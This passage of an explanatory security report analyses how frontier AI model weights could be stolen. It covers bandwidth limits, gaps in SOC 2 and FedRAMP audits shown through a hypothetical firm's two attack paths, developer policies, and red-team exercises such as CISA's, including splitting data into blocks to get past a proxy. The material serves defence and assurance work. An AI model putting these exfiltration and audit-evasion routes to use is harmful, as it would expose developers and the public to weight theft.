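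The table compares this with RAND's other example limits, all for a 1 TB model.

| Limit | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Time to send 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years |
| SL3 total of 1% a year | 10 GB | 1% | 25 years |
| One account at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years |
| SL4 total of 5% a year | 50 GB | 5% | 5 years |
| 50 accounts at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |
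| SL5 isolated network at 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |

The quotas therefore allow 60 times as much output as the SL3 total, and one account's quota alone exceeds that total. All 50 quotas together would stay within 1 percent a year only if the model took up at least 60 TB. RAND may have meant the quota as a limit for each person, with the total still applying to everyone combined. In that case, 50 researchers using their full quotas would exhaust the year's allowance in about six days. SL3 also allows up to 100 people this kind of access, which would double the 600 GB if each had a quota.

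A company that set a quota for each account but no limit on the total across accounts would leave its weights open to theft, even if all 50 accounts stayed within their quotas. An inspector who checked each account separately would find no violation.

The five-month figure assumes that one attacker controls every account, uses each quota in full, goes unnoticed and can convert the weights to 4 bits before sending them out. The conversion is likely to be possible on a system that lets users run any code. Controlling all 50 accounts is the hardest part. Phishing 50 researchers would probably attract attention, but an attacker who took over the login system could get all the accounts at once, or could create new ones if nothing else enforced the maximum. Defenders would also have months to notice, through SL3's monitoring, that every researcher was suddenly using a full quota.

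Other assumptions favor the defender. Many large models are divided into parts called experts, and only some of them handle any given input. RAND thinks stealing a quarter of such a model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. A 1 TB model would then count as 100 GB, which the 50 accounts could send out in two months. At 10 GB a year, sending out that much would still take ten years, by which time the model would probably be worth much less.

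### Stricter limits and what they cost

At SL4, the company has to enforce the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a little data, so that an attacker who controls all the software still can't raise it. RAND suggests a total limit of 5 percent of the weights per year. This is higher than the SL3 percentage, but it covers every continuous connection out of the protected area, while SL3's limit covers only some of the ways to reach the weights.

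For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5 percent a year allows about 1,600 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 tokens per second, enough to serve eight customers at once at 50 tokens per second each. A company with millions of customers would need a far looser limit or a great many protected areas.

RAND allows several protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights. Because the copies are identical, an attacker could take a different part from each. Five areas that each send out 50 GB a year would together release enough data for a complete 4-bit copy. To protect the model, the limit on outgoing data has to apply to all the areas combined.

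RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that compancould introduce them with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The figures suggest that strict limits suit research much better than a popular public service. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research, and that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

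At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network by any means, including on disks. For a 1 TB model, this is as much as the 50 researchers' quotas combined, but several people must approve each removal, and each storage device may hold at most 1 percent of the weights. SL5 also includes the measures of the lower levels, so the 5 percent limit still applies to network connections. The 50 GB allowance adds up to 600 GB a year, which is 5 percent of a 12 TB model, so it makes more sense for larger models.

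Even a perfectly enforced limit on outbound data leaves some routes open. Companies sometimes need to move the full weights, for example to set up a new data center. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows this if several people approve, including a senior executive. An attacker who could deceive or impersonate the approvers wouldn't need the slow connection. Attackers can also train an imitation on a model's answers, which RAND lists as a separate vector. Answers take up little space, so the limit does less to prevent this.

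### Design work on SL5

The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in March 2026 and was updated in June. It concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and specialized hardware, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. A company that met every requirement would therefore still have more to do to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force (2026) aims to let AI companies switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

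The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* describes a network that may span several sites but has no outside connections. Within it, the weights sit in enclaves, isolated areas that run only approved and digitally signed code. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other measures fail. Staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices.

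The design is also meant to avoid some shared causes of failure. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product shouldn't expose the data. The AI chips are supposed to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer. According to the *Security Architecture Overview*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't yet meet this requirement, because their memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection could defeat the chip's as well.

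Another gap concerns what the standard calls composition attacks, in which an attacker takes data out by combining operations that are each authorized. Signing code doesn't prevent these attacks, because every program involved has a valid signature. The *Security Architecture Overview* says that current chips have no mechanism against them and names two promising approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the chip's built-in software checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The other is to allow only programs verified to be safe both alone and in combination. This wouldn't require chip makers to change their products, but it could complicate an AI company's own software.

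One of the standard's open questions is whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between enclaves against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no one can, companies might have to give up training a model across distant data centers, because they would have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical devices.

It is also unresolved whether a model could answer customers' requests at all under SL5, which Thiergart listed as an open problem in 2025. The network in the design supports development, training and internal use. RAND had proposed special hardware that would hold the weights permanently and release only the model's outputs, but it knew of no existing version.

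### From weights to research know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They list 44 attack vectors, including six they added for insights, such as getting an employee to reveal something in conversation. They state more plainly than the 2024 report that attackers usually chain several vectors from different categories, but their method still scores each vector separately, using the judgments of 20 experts.

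Limits on outbound data are of little use here because an insight may be only a few lines of code. At 400 KB an hour, an attacker could send out about two pages of text every minute. An employee could also describe the idea to someone in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on dividing information into compartments, so that a single break-in reveals only part of it. They define five insight security levels, which build on the levels for weights. At the second, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At the third, the company formally defines its compartments and uses its login systems to enforce them. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the fifth, staff in the most sensitive compartments may not have access to other compartments at the same time.

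The higher levels also address shared causes of failure more explicitly than the requirement for independent layers does. At the fourth level, companies must remove or minimize databases and services that several compartments share. Independent assessors test each compartment and look for ways around its boundaries, including ordinary work processes that cross them. At the fifth, the most sensitive compartments use different suppliers, so that one compromised product is less likely to give an attacker access to all of them.

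These measures could also help protect weights, although the new framework lets a company choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. That may be reasonable if the weights are the more likely target, but the company would have to make sure that nothing on its less protected research systems, such as a credential in a settings file, helps an attacker reach the weights.

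## Why control-by-control audits miss paths to the weights

To find out whether a research system can help someone reach the weights, a person has to look at the research system, the weight storage and whatever connects them. Customers and regulators can rarely do this themselves, so they rely on auditors, who mostly test controls one at a time.

The two best-known security audits are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a service provider under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification bodies check whether an organization meets it.

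### The steps of an audit

| Step | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Management describes the system that serves its customers | The organization draws the boundary of its security management |
| Choose the criteria | AICPA criteria for security, with four optional categories such as confidentiality | The standard's own requirements, plus controls chosen after a risk assessment and compared with a list of 93 |
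| Collect evidence | Samples, usually from a period of three to twelve months | Interviews, records and samples during audit visits |
| Rate exceptions | The auditor lists each one and judges whether the criterion is still met | The auditor records major or minor nonconformities |
| Report the result | An opinion, with a description of the tests | A certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks |

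Suppose Fernhill wants to sell its models to banks, and the banks ask for a SOC 2 report. The auditors check whether Fernhill's existing controls operate effectively, and they do. Whether an attacker can reach the weights is a separate question, and both paths are still open, one starting with phishing a researcher and the other with the supplier's stolen login.

### Systems left out of scope

Fernhill's management describes the system under audit as the service that answers customers' requests, including the public servers, weight storage and the firewall. The description leaves out the research group's shared files because no customer uses them. Nobody objects, because the banks mainly want to know what happens to their own data.

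One of the files excluded from the audit contains the service credential, so the auditor has no reason to ask where the researchers keep it. At weight storage, the auditor sees only an account with an owner, a documented purpose and a recently replaced credential. An attacker who reads the excluded file can log in to the audited system with that valid credential.

An ISO 27001 certificate also states its scope, so a careful reader can check what it covers. But the reader would have to already know that the research files matter, because the audit didn't examine whether they do. This problem is probably common at AI companies, since an audit of the public service covers only one of the five environments RAND considers for weights.

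### Criteria that don't mention a route

The SOC 2 criteria are general goals, such as restricting access to protected information. Each company writes its own controls for each goal, and the auditor tests those controls. Fernhill lists phishing training, access reviews, credential rules and a firewall. The criteria also require a risk assessment, and Fernhill's includes an entry for theft of the weights that lists these four controls. The auditor confirms that the entry exists and that management reviewed it, but nobody has to show that the four controls together would stop a thief.

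ISO 27001 requires a document that explains which of the 93 listed controls the organization uses and why it left out the others. This is a good way to find missing controls, but it doesn't reveal the paths an attacker could still take to the weights.

Criteria with fixed minimum values can also lead providers to aim only for the minimum. FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to set most of these values. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), almost no providers tried to exceed them. If a rule required some action every 30 days, providers aimed for 30 days, even if their commercial service did it daily. FedRAMP is now removing most of the values and letting providers document their own, which it expects to make controls more secure. But an assessor may then be checking a provider against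 an easy target that the provider chose.

### Vendors excluded by a carve-out

Under SOC 2, a vendor is a subservice organization if a company needs the vendor's controls to keep its promises to customers. Management can choose the inclusive method, in which the auditor tests the vendor's relevant controls as well as the company's, or the carve-out method. Under the carve-out method, the vendor's services fall outside the examination, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains. The company only has to describe what the vendor does and what kinds of controls the vendor should have.

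Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* describes the inclusive method as uncommon, which is understandable because a vendor would have to open its systems to the auditors of every customer that asked.

Fernhill's audit carves out the supplier that maintains the test machine. The auditor confirms that a manager approved the supplier's remote login and that the contract requires the supplier to protect it. Whether a thief can steal the login depends on the supplier's own laptops, staff and passwords. The auditor doesn't examine these, so the audit misses the start of the second path to the weights.

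The AICPA also offers a separate cybersecurity examination without this gap. In that examination, management is responsible for every control in its security program, including those that third parties perform, according to an appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Fernhill's banks, however, asked for SOC 2.

Fernhill can also read the supplier's SOC 2 report, if there is one. Schellman, an audit firm, advises companies to check whether the supplier's auditor noted exceptions that affect them, and whether they themselves do what the report lists as customers' responsibilities. This helps, but the report may not cover the supplier's own vendors, and then Fernhill would need their reports too.

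### Controls that each side leaves to the other

SOC reports also list controls that the company assumes others will run. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* distinguishes controls expected of customers from those expected of carved-out vendors. Such assumptions are often unavoidable. For example, a storage provider can't stop its customers from sharing their passwords.

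Assumptions in audit reports become a problem when two companies each depend on the other. The supplier's report assumes that customers turn off the maintenance login when no work is scheduled. Fernhill's report assumes that the supplier controls who can use the login. In fact, the login is always on, and several of the supplier's staff share it.

The supplier's auditor doesn't test whether Fernhill turns off the login, because that is Fernhill's job. Fernhill's auditor checks that someone reviewed the supplier's report and finds a signed review, but doesn't test how the supplier's staff use the login, because Fernhill excluded the supplier from the audit. Each report establishes that the login is safe if the other company does its part, but neither establishes that either company has done so.

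### Samples taken separately and at different times

An auditor who samples each control separately is unlikely to see both ends of a link. Suppose the audit does cover the research files, and the auditor examines 25 of 500 settings files and 5 of 40 service credentials. The chance that the samples include both the file with the credential and the credential's entry in the account list is

25/500 × 5/40 = 0.6 percent.

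Even then, the auditor would have to notice that the two belong together. Different people may test the two controls, using different spreadsheets.

Evidence can also be out of date by the time someone combines it. In March, Fernhill's auditor inspects the test machine and finds that it can't read the weights. In June, engineers let the nightly test program read them. In September, the auditor looks at the supplier's login and relies on the March inspection to conclude that the login can't be used to reach anything sensitive. Each observation was correct when the auditor made it, but the conclusion is wrong because the March finding stopped being true in June.

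The interval can be much longer than six months. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors for the older Rev5 certification must examine a core list of controls every year. They may spread the others over three years, although FedRAMP recommends testing all of them each time. SOC 2 reports also leave gaps between one period and the next. Companies often cover these with a management letter stating that nothing important has changed. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, warns that such a letter is not audit evidence.

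### Findings rated one at a time

Suppose a stricter auditor finds two problems at Fernhill. The credential is in a shared settings file, and the firewall doesn't distinguish Fernhill's account with the cloud provider from anyone else's. The auditor rates the first as minor because the file is behind a login, and the second as minor because the provider is an approved destination. Each rating would be reasonable if the other problem didn't exist. Together, the two problems let an attacker who has hijacked a researcher's session send out the weights.

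FedRAMP's latest rules partly address this. Under *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), providers rate each vulnerability from N1, for minimal effects on federal agencies, to N5, for debilitating effects on more than one agency. They "should" consider how it interacts with vulnerabilities they found earlier, and they "must" assume that attackers can automate its exploitation unless they have evidence to the contrary, which is a sensible response to AI agents.

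The interaction rule is only a recommendation, though, and each vulnerability still gets its own rating. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives providers in its second-highest class two days to reduce an N5 vulnerability that attackers can probably exploit from the internet, and 192 days for an N2 vulnerability that attackers probably can't exploit. After 192 days, a provider has to list an unresolved vulnerability as accepted, and FedRAMP advises agencies that they generally need to review accepted vulnerabilities only if they are rated above N2. Two N2 vulnerabilities that combine into an N5 could therefore stay in place without any agency reviewing them.

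FedRAMP also tells providers that attackers are unlikely to be able to exploit most vulnerabilities that scanners find, because doing so would require unrealistic circumstances. That is probably true, but a reviewer can judge circumstances unrealistic simply because an attacker would first need to exploit three other weaknesses.

### Compensating controls that are on the path

An auditor may excuse an exception if another control makes up for it. When the stricter auditor objects to the credential in the settings file, Fernhill's managers reply that only logged-in users can read the file, and that the firewall would stop anyone from sending the weights to an unapproved address. The auditor tests the login and the firewall, finds that both work, and accepts them as compensating controls.

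Both controls are on the attacker's path, but the attacker already has a researcher's session by the time the login matters, and the firewall allows uploads to the attacker's rented account. A control makes up for a weakness only if it would stop an attacker who has reached that weakness, with everything they have gained on the way. Testing whether the login rejects a stranger doesn't show whether it would stop that attacker.

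A better compensating control on the phishing path would still work at that point. For example, weight storage could accept the credential only from the test machine.

### A clean report

Fernhill gets an unqualified opinion, the best result available. The auditor concludes that its controls were suitably designed and operated effectively, giving reasonable assurance that Fernhill met its commitments under the criteria. This conclusion holds only if the controls assigned to customers and carved-out vendors also worked. An ISO 27001 auditor might record the settings file as a minor nonconformity and recommend certification once Fernhill had a plan to correct it.

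These documents contain no false statements, but an attacker can still copy the weights by either path. A bank that reads "operated effectively" may reasonably believe that an attacker can't.

### The auditors' reply

An auditor could answer that the bank has misread the report. The opinion gives reasonable assurance, rather than certainty, that a described system met stated criteria over a particular period. No amount of testing could show that a company can't be breached, so no honest auditor could certify it. Asking a narrow question is also useful. If several competent auditors would give much the same answer, customers can compare companies, and a company can't easily shop for a favorable opinion.

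Audits also catch the kinds of failed and missing controls that helped the attackers at LastPass, Microsoft and Vercel. An auditor who makes a company find its forgotten accounts and turn on multifactor authentication probably prevents more thefts than one who spends the same week working out an ingenious attack chain.

The auditing profession also has rules about combined weaknesses. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, auditors must judge whether deficiencies are material weaknesses "individually or in combination". Several less severe deficiencies that affect the same account may together be a material weakness. Auditors must consider how the deficiencies interact and whether the controls depend on each other. A compensating control counts only if it is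 precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. If a company has even one material weakness, its controls cannot be considered effective.

PCAOB auditors also often perform walkthroughs. They follow one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question people at each important point. They do this partly to find where a necessary control is missing. A walkthrough is much closer to tracing an attacker's path than checking a list of controls is.

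### How far the financial rules reach

These rules show that auditors can reason about combinations when a standard requires it, but following the rules would still not uncover Fernhill's paths, because the PCAOB standard concerns errors in financial statements. Auditors consider the theft of assets only where it could cause a material error, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and does not change the accounts.

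The PCAOB's rule on combinations also starts from deficiencies, and Fernhill's first auditor found none to combine because all four controls passed. The rule would help the stricter auditor, who found two minor problems, but auditors don't have to search for deficiencies that would fall short of a material weakness even in combination.

Walkthroughs are the more promising part to borrow, but they follow a transaction along the path managers intended, and an attacker wouldn't keep to that path. To use the method for weights, the auditor would have to start from a researcher's hijacked session and check at each point what else the attacker could reach from it.

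Auditors under the PCAOB standard may also skip testing redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective. One reliable check is often enough for financial records, but RAND's benchmarks for protecting weights make redundancy an objective from SL3 upward, so an auditor would have to test every layer.

### How far FedRAMP's penetration tests reach

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. FedRAMP (2022) requires tests from six directions where they apply, including an outsider attacking the service and one customer attacking another. Testers work on the production system, and for some tests they use the most powerful account a customer can have. For several years, this federal program has also required testers to report the chain, or "access path", when several vulnerabilities could combine into a sophisticated attack.

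But the required tests leave out the links that matter at Fernhill. Testers send phishing messages to the provider's administrators and count how many click or enter a password. Victims see a page that explains the trick, and the testers must destroy any passwords they collect. FedRAMP describes the purpose as testing "user compliance", so the test doesn't continue from a victim's account to whatever that account can reach.

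An earlier version of the guidance did cover that link by requiring testers to attack the provider's management systems from inside its corporate network, starting from what Schellman describes as a compromised employee workstation. Coalfire's *FedRAMP New Penetration Test Guidance* reports that the 2022 version dropped this test, which had always been difficult to coordinate. A breach of the corporate network is still on the list of threats testers should consider, so a diligent team may test for one anyway.

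FedRAMP testing can also miss attack paths through suppliers. FedRAMP tells planners not to exploit business relationships with suppliers or customers, and leaves those relationships to the ordinary control checks. Testers don't have to retest underlying cloud services that have their own FedRAMP authorization, unless the provider relies on those services for its own security features.

FedRAMP's new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). For Rev5 certifications in the two highest classes, FedRAMP requires assessors to examine the provider's independent penetration testing and red team exercises every year. But Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, a consultant's guide, interprets the rules as letting the provider decide what penetration tests cover and how often to run them. It warns that a test excluding the most likely targets "produces a clean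 report that means nothing".

FedRAMP is also replacing Rev5 with a more automated type of certification called 20x. It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will normally last until at least the end of 2028. The detection rules for both types list penetration testing as one of many suitable techniques. Assessors summarize their findings separately for each security practice and add an overall summary. The overall summary could include a chain that crosses several practices, but FedRAMP doesn't require assessors to look for one.

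All of this concerns the cloud service a company sells to the government. An AI developer could have its public service certified and tested every year while its research network, which holds other copies of the weights, stays outside the boundary of the certification and tests.

### What frontier developers say about their weights

Developers can describe how they protect weights by listing their controls or by naming the attackers they intend to stop. RAND developed its security levels partly because outsiders had no common way to tell how much security a company's measures actually provided, and a list of controls leaves readers to work that out. A claim to stop certain attackers, such as criminal groups, covers whole attack paths, at least in principle, because it is false if one of them reaches the weights by combining minor weaknesses.

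Anthropic's history of its policy (2026) includes the controls it planned in October 2024 for ASL-3, its name for a set of protections for more dangerous models. Access to weights would be temporary and require a hardware device and authorization from several people. Researchers would get tools that didn't give them direct access to the weights. Fake weights would serve as a trap for intruders, and outside red teams would simulate malicious insiders and compromised suppliers.

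Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. The standard behind them was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers, but it excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically, for example with novel attack chains. On May 14, eight days before the activation, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

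These exclusions may have accurately reflected what the company could achieve, but they also left out many of the people best able to find an unusual path. An insider already knows which settings file contains a credential, while Fernhill's attacker had to find that out.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, is less specific about controls. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", and to publish updates in its regular Risk Reports. The policy's separate recommendations for the whole industry include security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could help well-funded teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the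 company reasons that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own industry recommendation for less dangerous models. That recommendation calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. It suggests central control of third-party applications, the kind of software through which Cathedral later entered Anthropic's business systems.

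The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly lists controls, including layered defenses, access management and regular checks by outside auditors. It has no scale of attackers like RAND's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, and so indirectly to attackers. It recommends these levels for the industry but doesn't certify that Google has reached them.

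None of the three companies appears to have published an outside review that tested a whole path to its weights. Anthropic provides for external review of its Risk Reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request one. Reviewers judge the company's evidence and arguments, which can be valuable, but they don't have to try the path. The closest public tests are the intrusions by Hacktron AI at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic. Both intrusions crossed several systems, but neither was an attempt to reach weights.

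### What the EU code and SB 53 require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories have to set a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders, and then implement measures that meet it. The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as access restrictions and encryption, but signatories can substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

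This is a better basis for examining paths than a list of controls, because a signatory hasn't met its goal if the attackers it named still have an open path they could use. The code's measures for checking security also include outside security reviews and red-teaming. But the code doesn't explicitly require anyone to assess how weaknesses combine or to trace the routes to the weights. A signatory could present separate evidence for each measure and argue that it has therefore met the goal.

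California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in separate documents.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security or name attackers that the practices must stop. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks, but the law doesn't require an independent test of weight security. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If Fernhill were large enough for the law to apply, it could satisfy the provision on weights by publishing an accurate description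 of its four controls and continuing to operate them.

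## Testing whole paths and what the results prove

A more direct way to find out whether a thief could copy Fernhill's weights is to hire a red team to try. The team gets a target and chooses its own route. It can use anything the company's controls together allow, including steps that aren't on any auditor's checklist.

### Where testers start and what they try to reach

In an objective-based exercise, the red team starts outside the organization with little or no inside information and tries to reach an agreed system or file. The defenders usually don't know about it, so the exercise also tests whether they notice an intruder. But the testers may spend most of their time getting in and have little left to test the systems inside.

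An assumed-breach test skips that stage. The owner gives the testers an ordinary employee's account or laptop, on the theory that a determined attacker will eventually get one. With a researcher's session at Fernhill, they would soon find the service credential in the group's files. Such a test helps to measure how likely the later layers are to fail once the outermost one has failed, which separate tests of each layer can't do. It doesn't show how hard the session is to steal.

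Testers can also start at the target, the system that holds the weights, and try to get a file out of the network from there. This checks the last link of many paths at once.

### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have turned red teaming into a formal procedure. UK regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar one, TIBER-EU, for authorities across Europe to adopt. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that ordinary penetration tests often examine one system in isolation and don't assess an attack on the whole organization, including its staff.

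The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the procedure. The regulator picks services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system, and the bank proposes the systems behind each one. They agree on what an attacker might try to do to those systems, and these goals become the "flags" that testers try to capture. One outside company studies who might attack the bank and writes scenarios, and another carries them out on live systems. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test.

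The testers write down the prerequisites, target and expected result of each step in a scenario, much as in an attack graph. CBEST also requires participants to consider scenarios with a malicious employee or a compromised supplier. These can be run as assumed-breach tests, in which the testers start with a real user's profile and permissions. The Bank of England values such scenarios because banks may have fewer defenses inside their networks than at the edge.

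If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", meaning help or information that lets them continue along the path. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test reports allows this only when they can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The report must list every leg-up, along with the flags the testers reached and those they didn't. Testers who reach a flag after a leg-up have shown that the rest of the path works, but not that an attacker could get past the point where the testers needed help.

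A CBEST project takes about 9 to 12 months, including roughly 14 weeks of testing. The ECB says three years between tests is the norm because of the cost and effort involved. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to undergo threat-led testing at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

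| Method | What the testers receive | What they try to reach | What counts as success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-based red team | Permission and a target | An agreed system or file | Reaching it, preferably unnoticed | Months of skilled work, much of it on getting in |
| Assumed breach | An employee's account or device | An agreed system or file | Reaching it from that start | Less, since the testers skip the first stage |
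| CBEST and TIBER-EU | Research on likely attackers and on the bank's weak points, plus leg-ups if needed | Flags on live systems | Each flag counts separately; there is no overall pass or fail | Two outside companies and most of a year |
| Exfiltration from inside | Access to the protected system | A machine outside the network | Test data arrives there | Little for automated attempts, skilled staff for manual ones |

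The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. These are individual steps, so the figure doesn't show how many flags the testers captured. Some of the weaknesses resemble Fernhill's. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, development systems were poorly separated from live ones, and monitoring missed data leaving the network. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Testers still found these problems after regulators had tested large financial institutions for over a decade, so it would be surprising if AI developers had none of them.

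### Five months inside a federal agency

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red team exercises and has published detailed accounts of some. CISA (2024) describes a SILENTSHIELD assessment of a large civilian federal agency in 2023. The assessment lasted about eight months, and for the last three the red team worked openly with the defenders.

The team got in by two routes. One, through an unpatched web server, led to servers running the Solaris operating system. Any user could read old backup files there, which contained a scrambled administrator password weak enough to guess. Most of the servers had similar local accounts, so this password opened many of them. The team then captured the password of an account that the agency's security scanner used. This gave the team control of every Solaris server, but no login for the agency's Windows network.

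The team first got in there by phishing. From one employee's workstation, it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had broad administrative rights and passwords more than eight years old. The agency's identity management system blocked common ways of misusing stolen logins, but these accounts weren't enrolled in it. The team eventually took over a Windows domain administrator's session, because domain administrators sometimes used the same machines as lower-level administrators.

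The team continued beyond the agency's own network, using trust relationships to obtain a login from one partner organization and then reach a machine at a second. CISA notes that regular audits rarely test such routes because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors that disclose little.

The joint phase began after five months, when the team told the agency's security center about the exercise. The center did not appear to be investigating the intrusion by then, despite plenty of signs. Security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the original phishing file, but staff didn't always review the alerts. A bug caused one tool to send out 8 gigabytes in an afternoon without raising an alarm. System administrators had investigated strange traffic for weeks without the security center's knowledge. The defenders also left one kind of outbound traffic unmonitored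 because they thought their parent organization was watching it. Fernhill and its supplier made the same mistake about the maintenance login.

Most of the links were plain failures, such as the missing update and the weak passwords, so the exercise is not an example of sound controls combining badly. But testing the whole path showed that an intruder could reach two other organizations and that alerts about the intrusion would go unread. A scan could have found the unpatched server, but it probably would have missed both of those problems.

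CISA recommends layering several kinds of defense, separating parts of the network more strongly, and monitoring for unusual behavior instead of known attack tools. It also found that responsibility for security tools was spread across so many teams that the defenders couldn't update their detection rules quickly.

### A company that noticed part of the attack

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month exercise that a critical infrastructure organization requested. The testers started with no knowledge of the organization's systems. They sent phishing messages to 13 people, one of whom opened the malicious files, but a control the testers hadn't known about stopped the files from working.

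The team then found a program on a web server that let anyone who knew of it run commands there. An outside researcher had probably left it behind during an earlier flaw-reporting program. The organization's security staff had warned about the server's outdated software, and management had accepted the risk. The staff later put a firewall in front of the server as a compensating control, but set it to monitor traffic and not block it.

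From the server, the team could read a shared file system that held the home directories of hundreds of users, and it collected 61 private login keys there. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled a server that manages logins for the Windows network.

These defenders did better than the federal agency's. After CISA reported the web server flaw to them, they found much of the red team's activity on their Linux machines and reduced the team's access to just four computers. The team and its contacts at the organization then asked the defenders to watch without interfering so the exercise could continue. The team's later progress is therefore good evidence about the paths, but poor evidence about whether an attacker would have had time to use them. We also don't know whether the defenders would have started looking without CISA's warning.

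The team got into several sensitive business systems and a screen for monitoring industrial equipment. It was running out of time and never found a way into the network the equipment was on.

During the exercise, the team also tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data, but a proxy (a server that relays web traffic) probably blocked it. When the team split the data into 100 MB blocks, all of it got out. Hours later, the defenders blocked the destination and removed the team's access to the machine. That was too late to stop the 1 GB transfer, but it might have been soon enough to stop someone from taking a full copy of a large model's weights, since a 250 GB copy would take 2,500 such blocks. A test for an AI developer therefore needs a file of realistic size.

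### What RAND asks of testers

At SL2, RAND calls for an accredited outside company to review and test the system. SL3 requires an elite outside team with enough funding for complicated attacks. The team gets the system's design and code, employee credentials so it can act as an insider, and any other access that would help it test other parts of the system. It pays special attention to the software people use the weights through and how that software checks their identity.

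This much help makes up for some of the testers' lack of time, though it may seem unrealistic. A tester who reads the design of Fernhill's storage can start looking for a way past it without the months a criminal group might spend learning how it works.

At SL4, the outside team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and RAND adds two kinds of exfiltration attempt. In the first, software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet, which could reveal that a recent network change has opened a route. In the second, people start from the server that holds the weights and search for unusual ways out. RAND doesn't say how much funding is enough or how many manual attempts to make, so two companies could both claim to meet the requirement after very different amounts of work.

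### What a success or a failure proves

One successful test proves that a path existed that day, from the testers' starting point and with the help they received. That is enough reason for the company to close the path, without any statistics.

A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and *n* independent attempts all fail. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

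1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true success rate were any higher, *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

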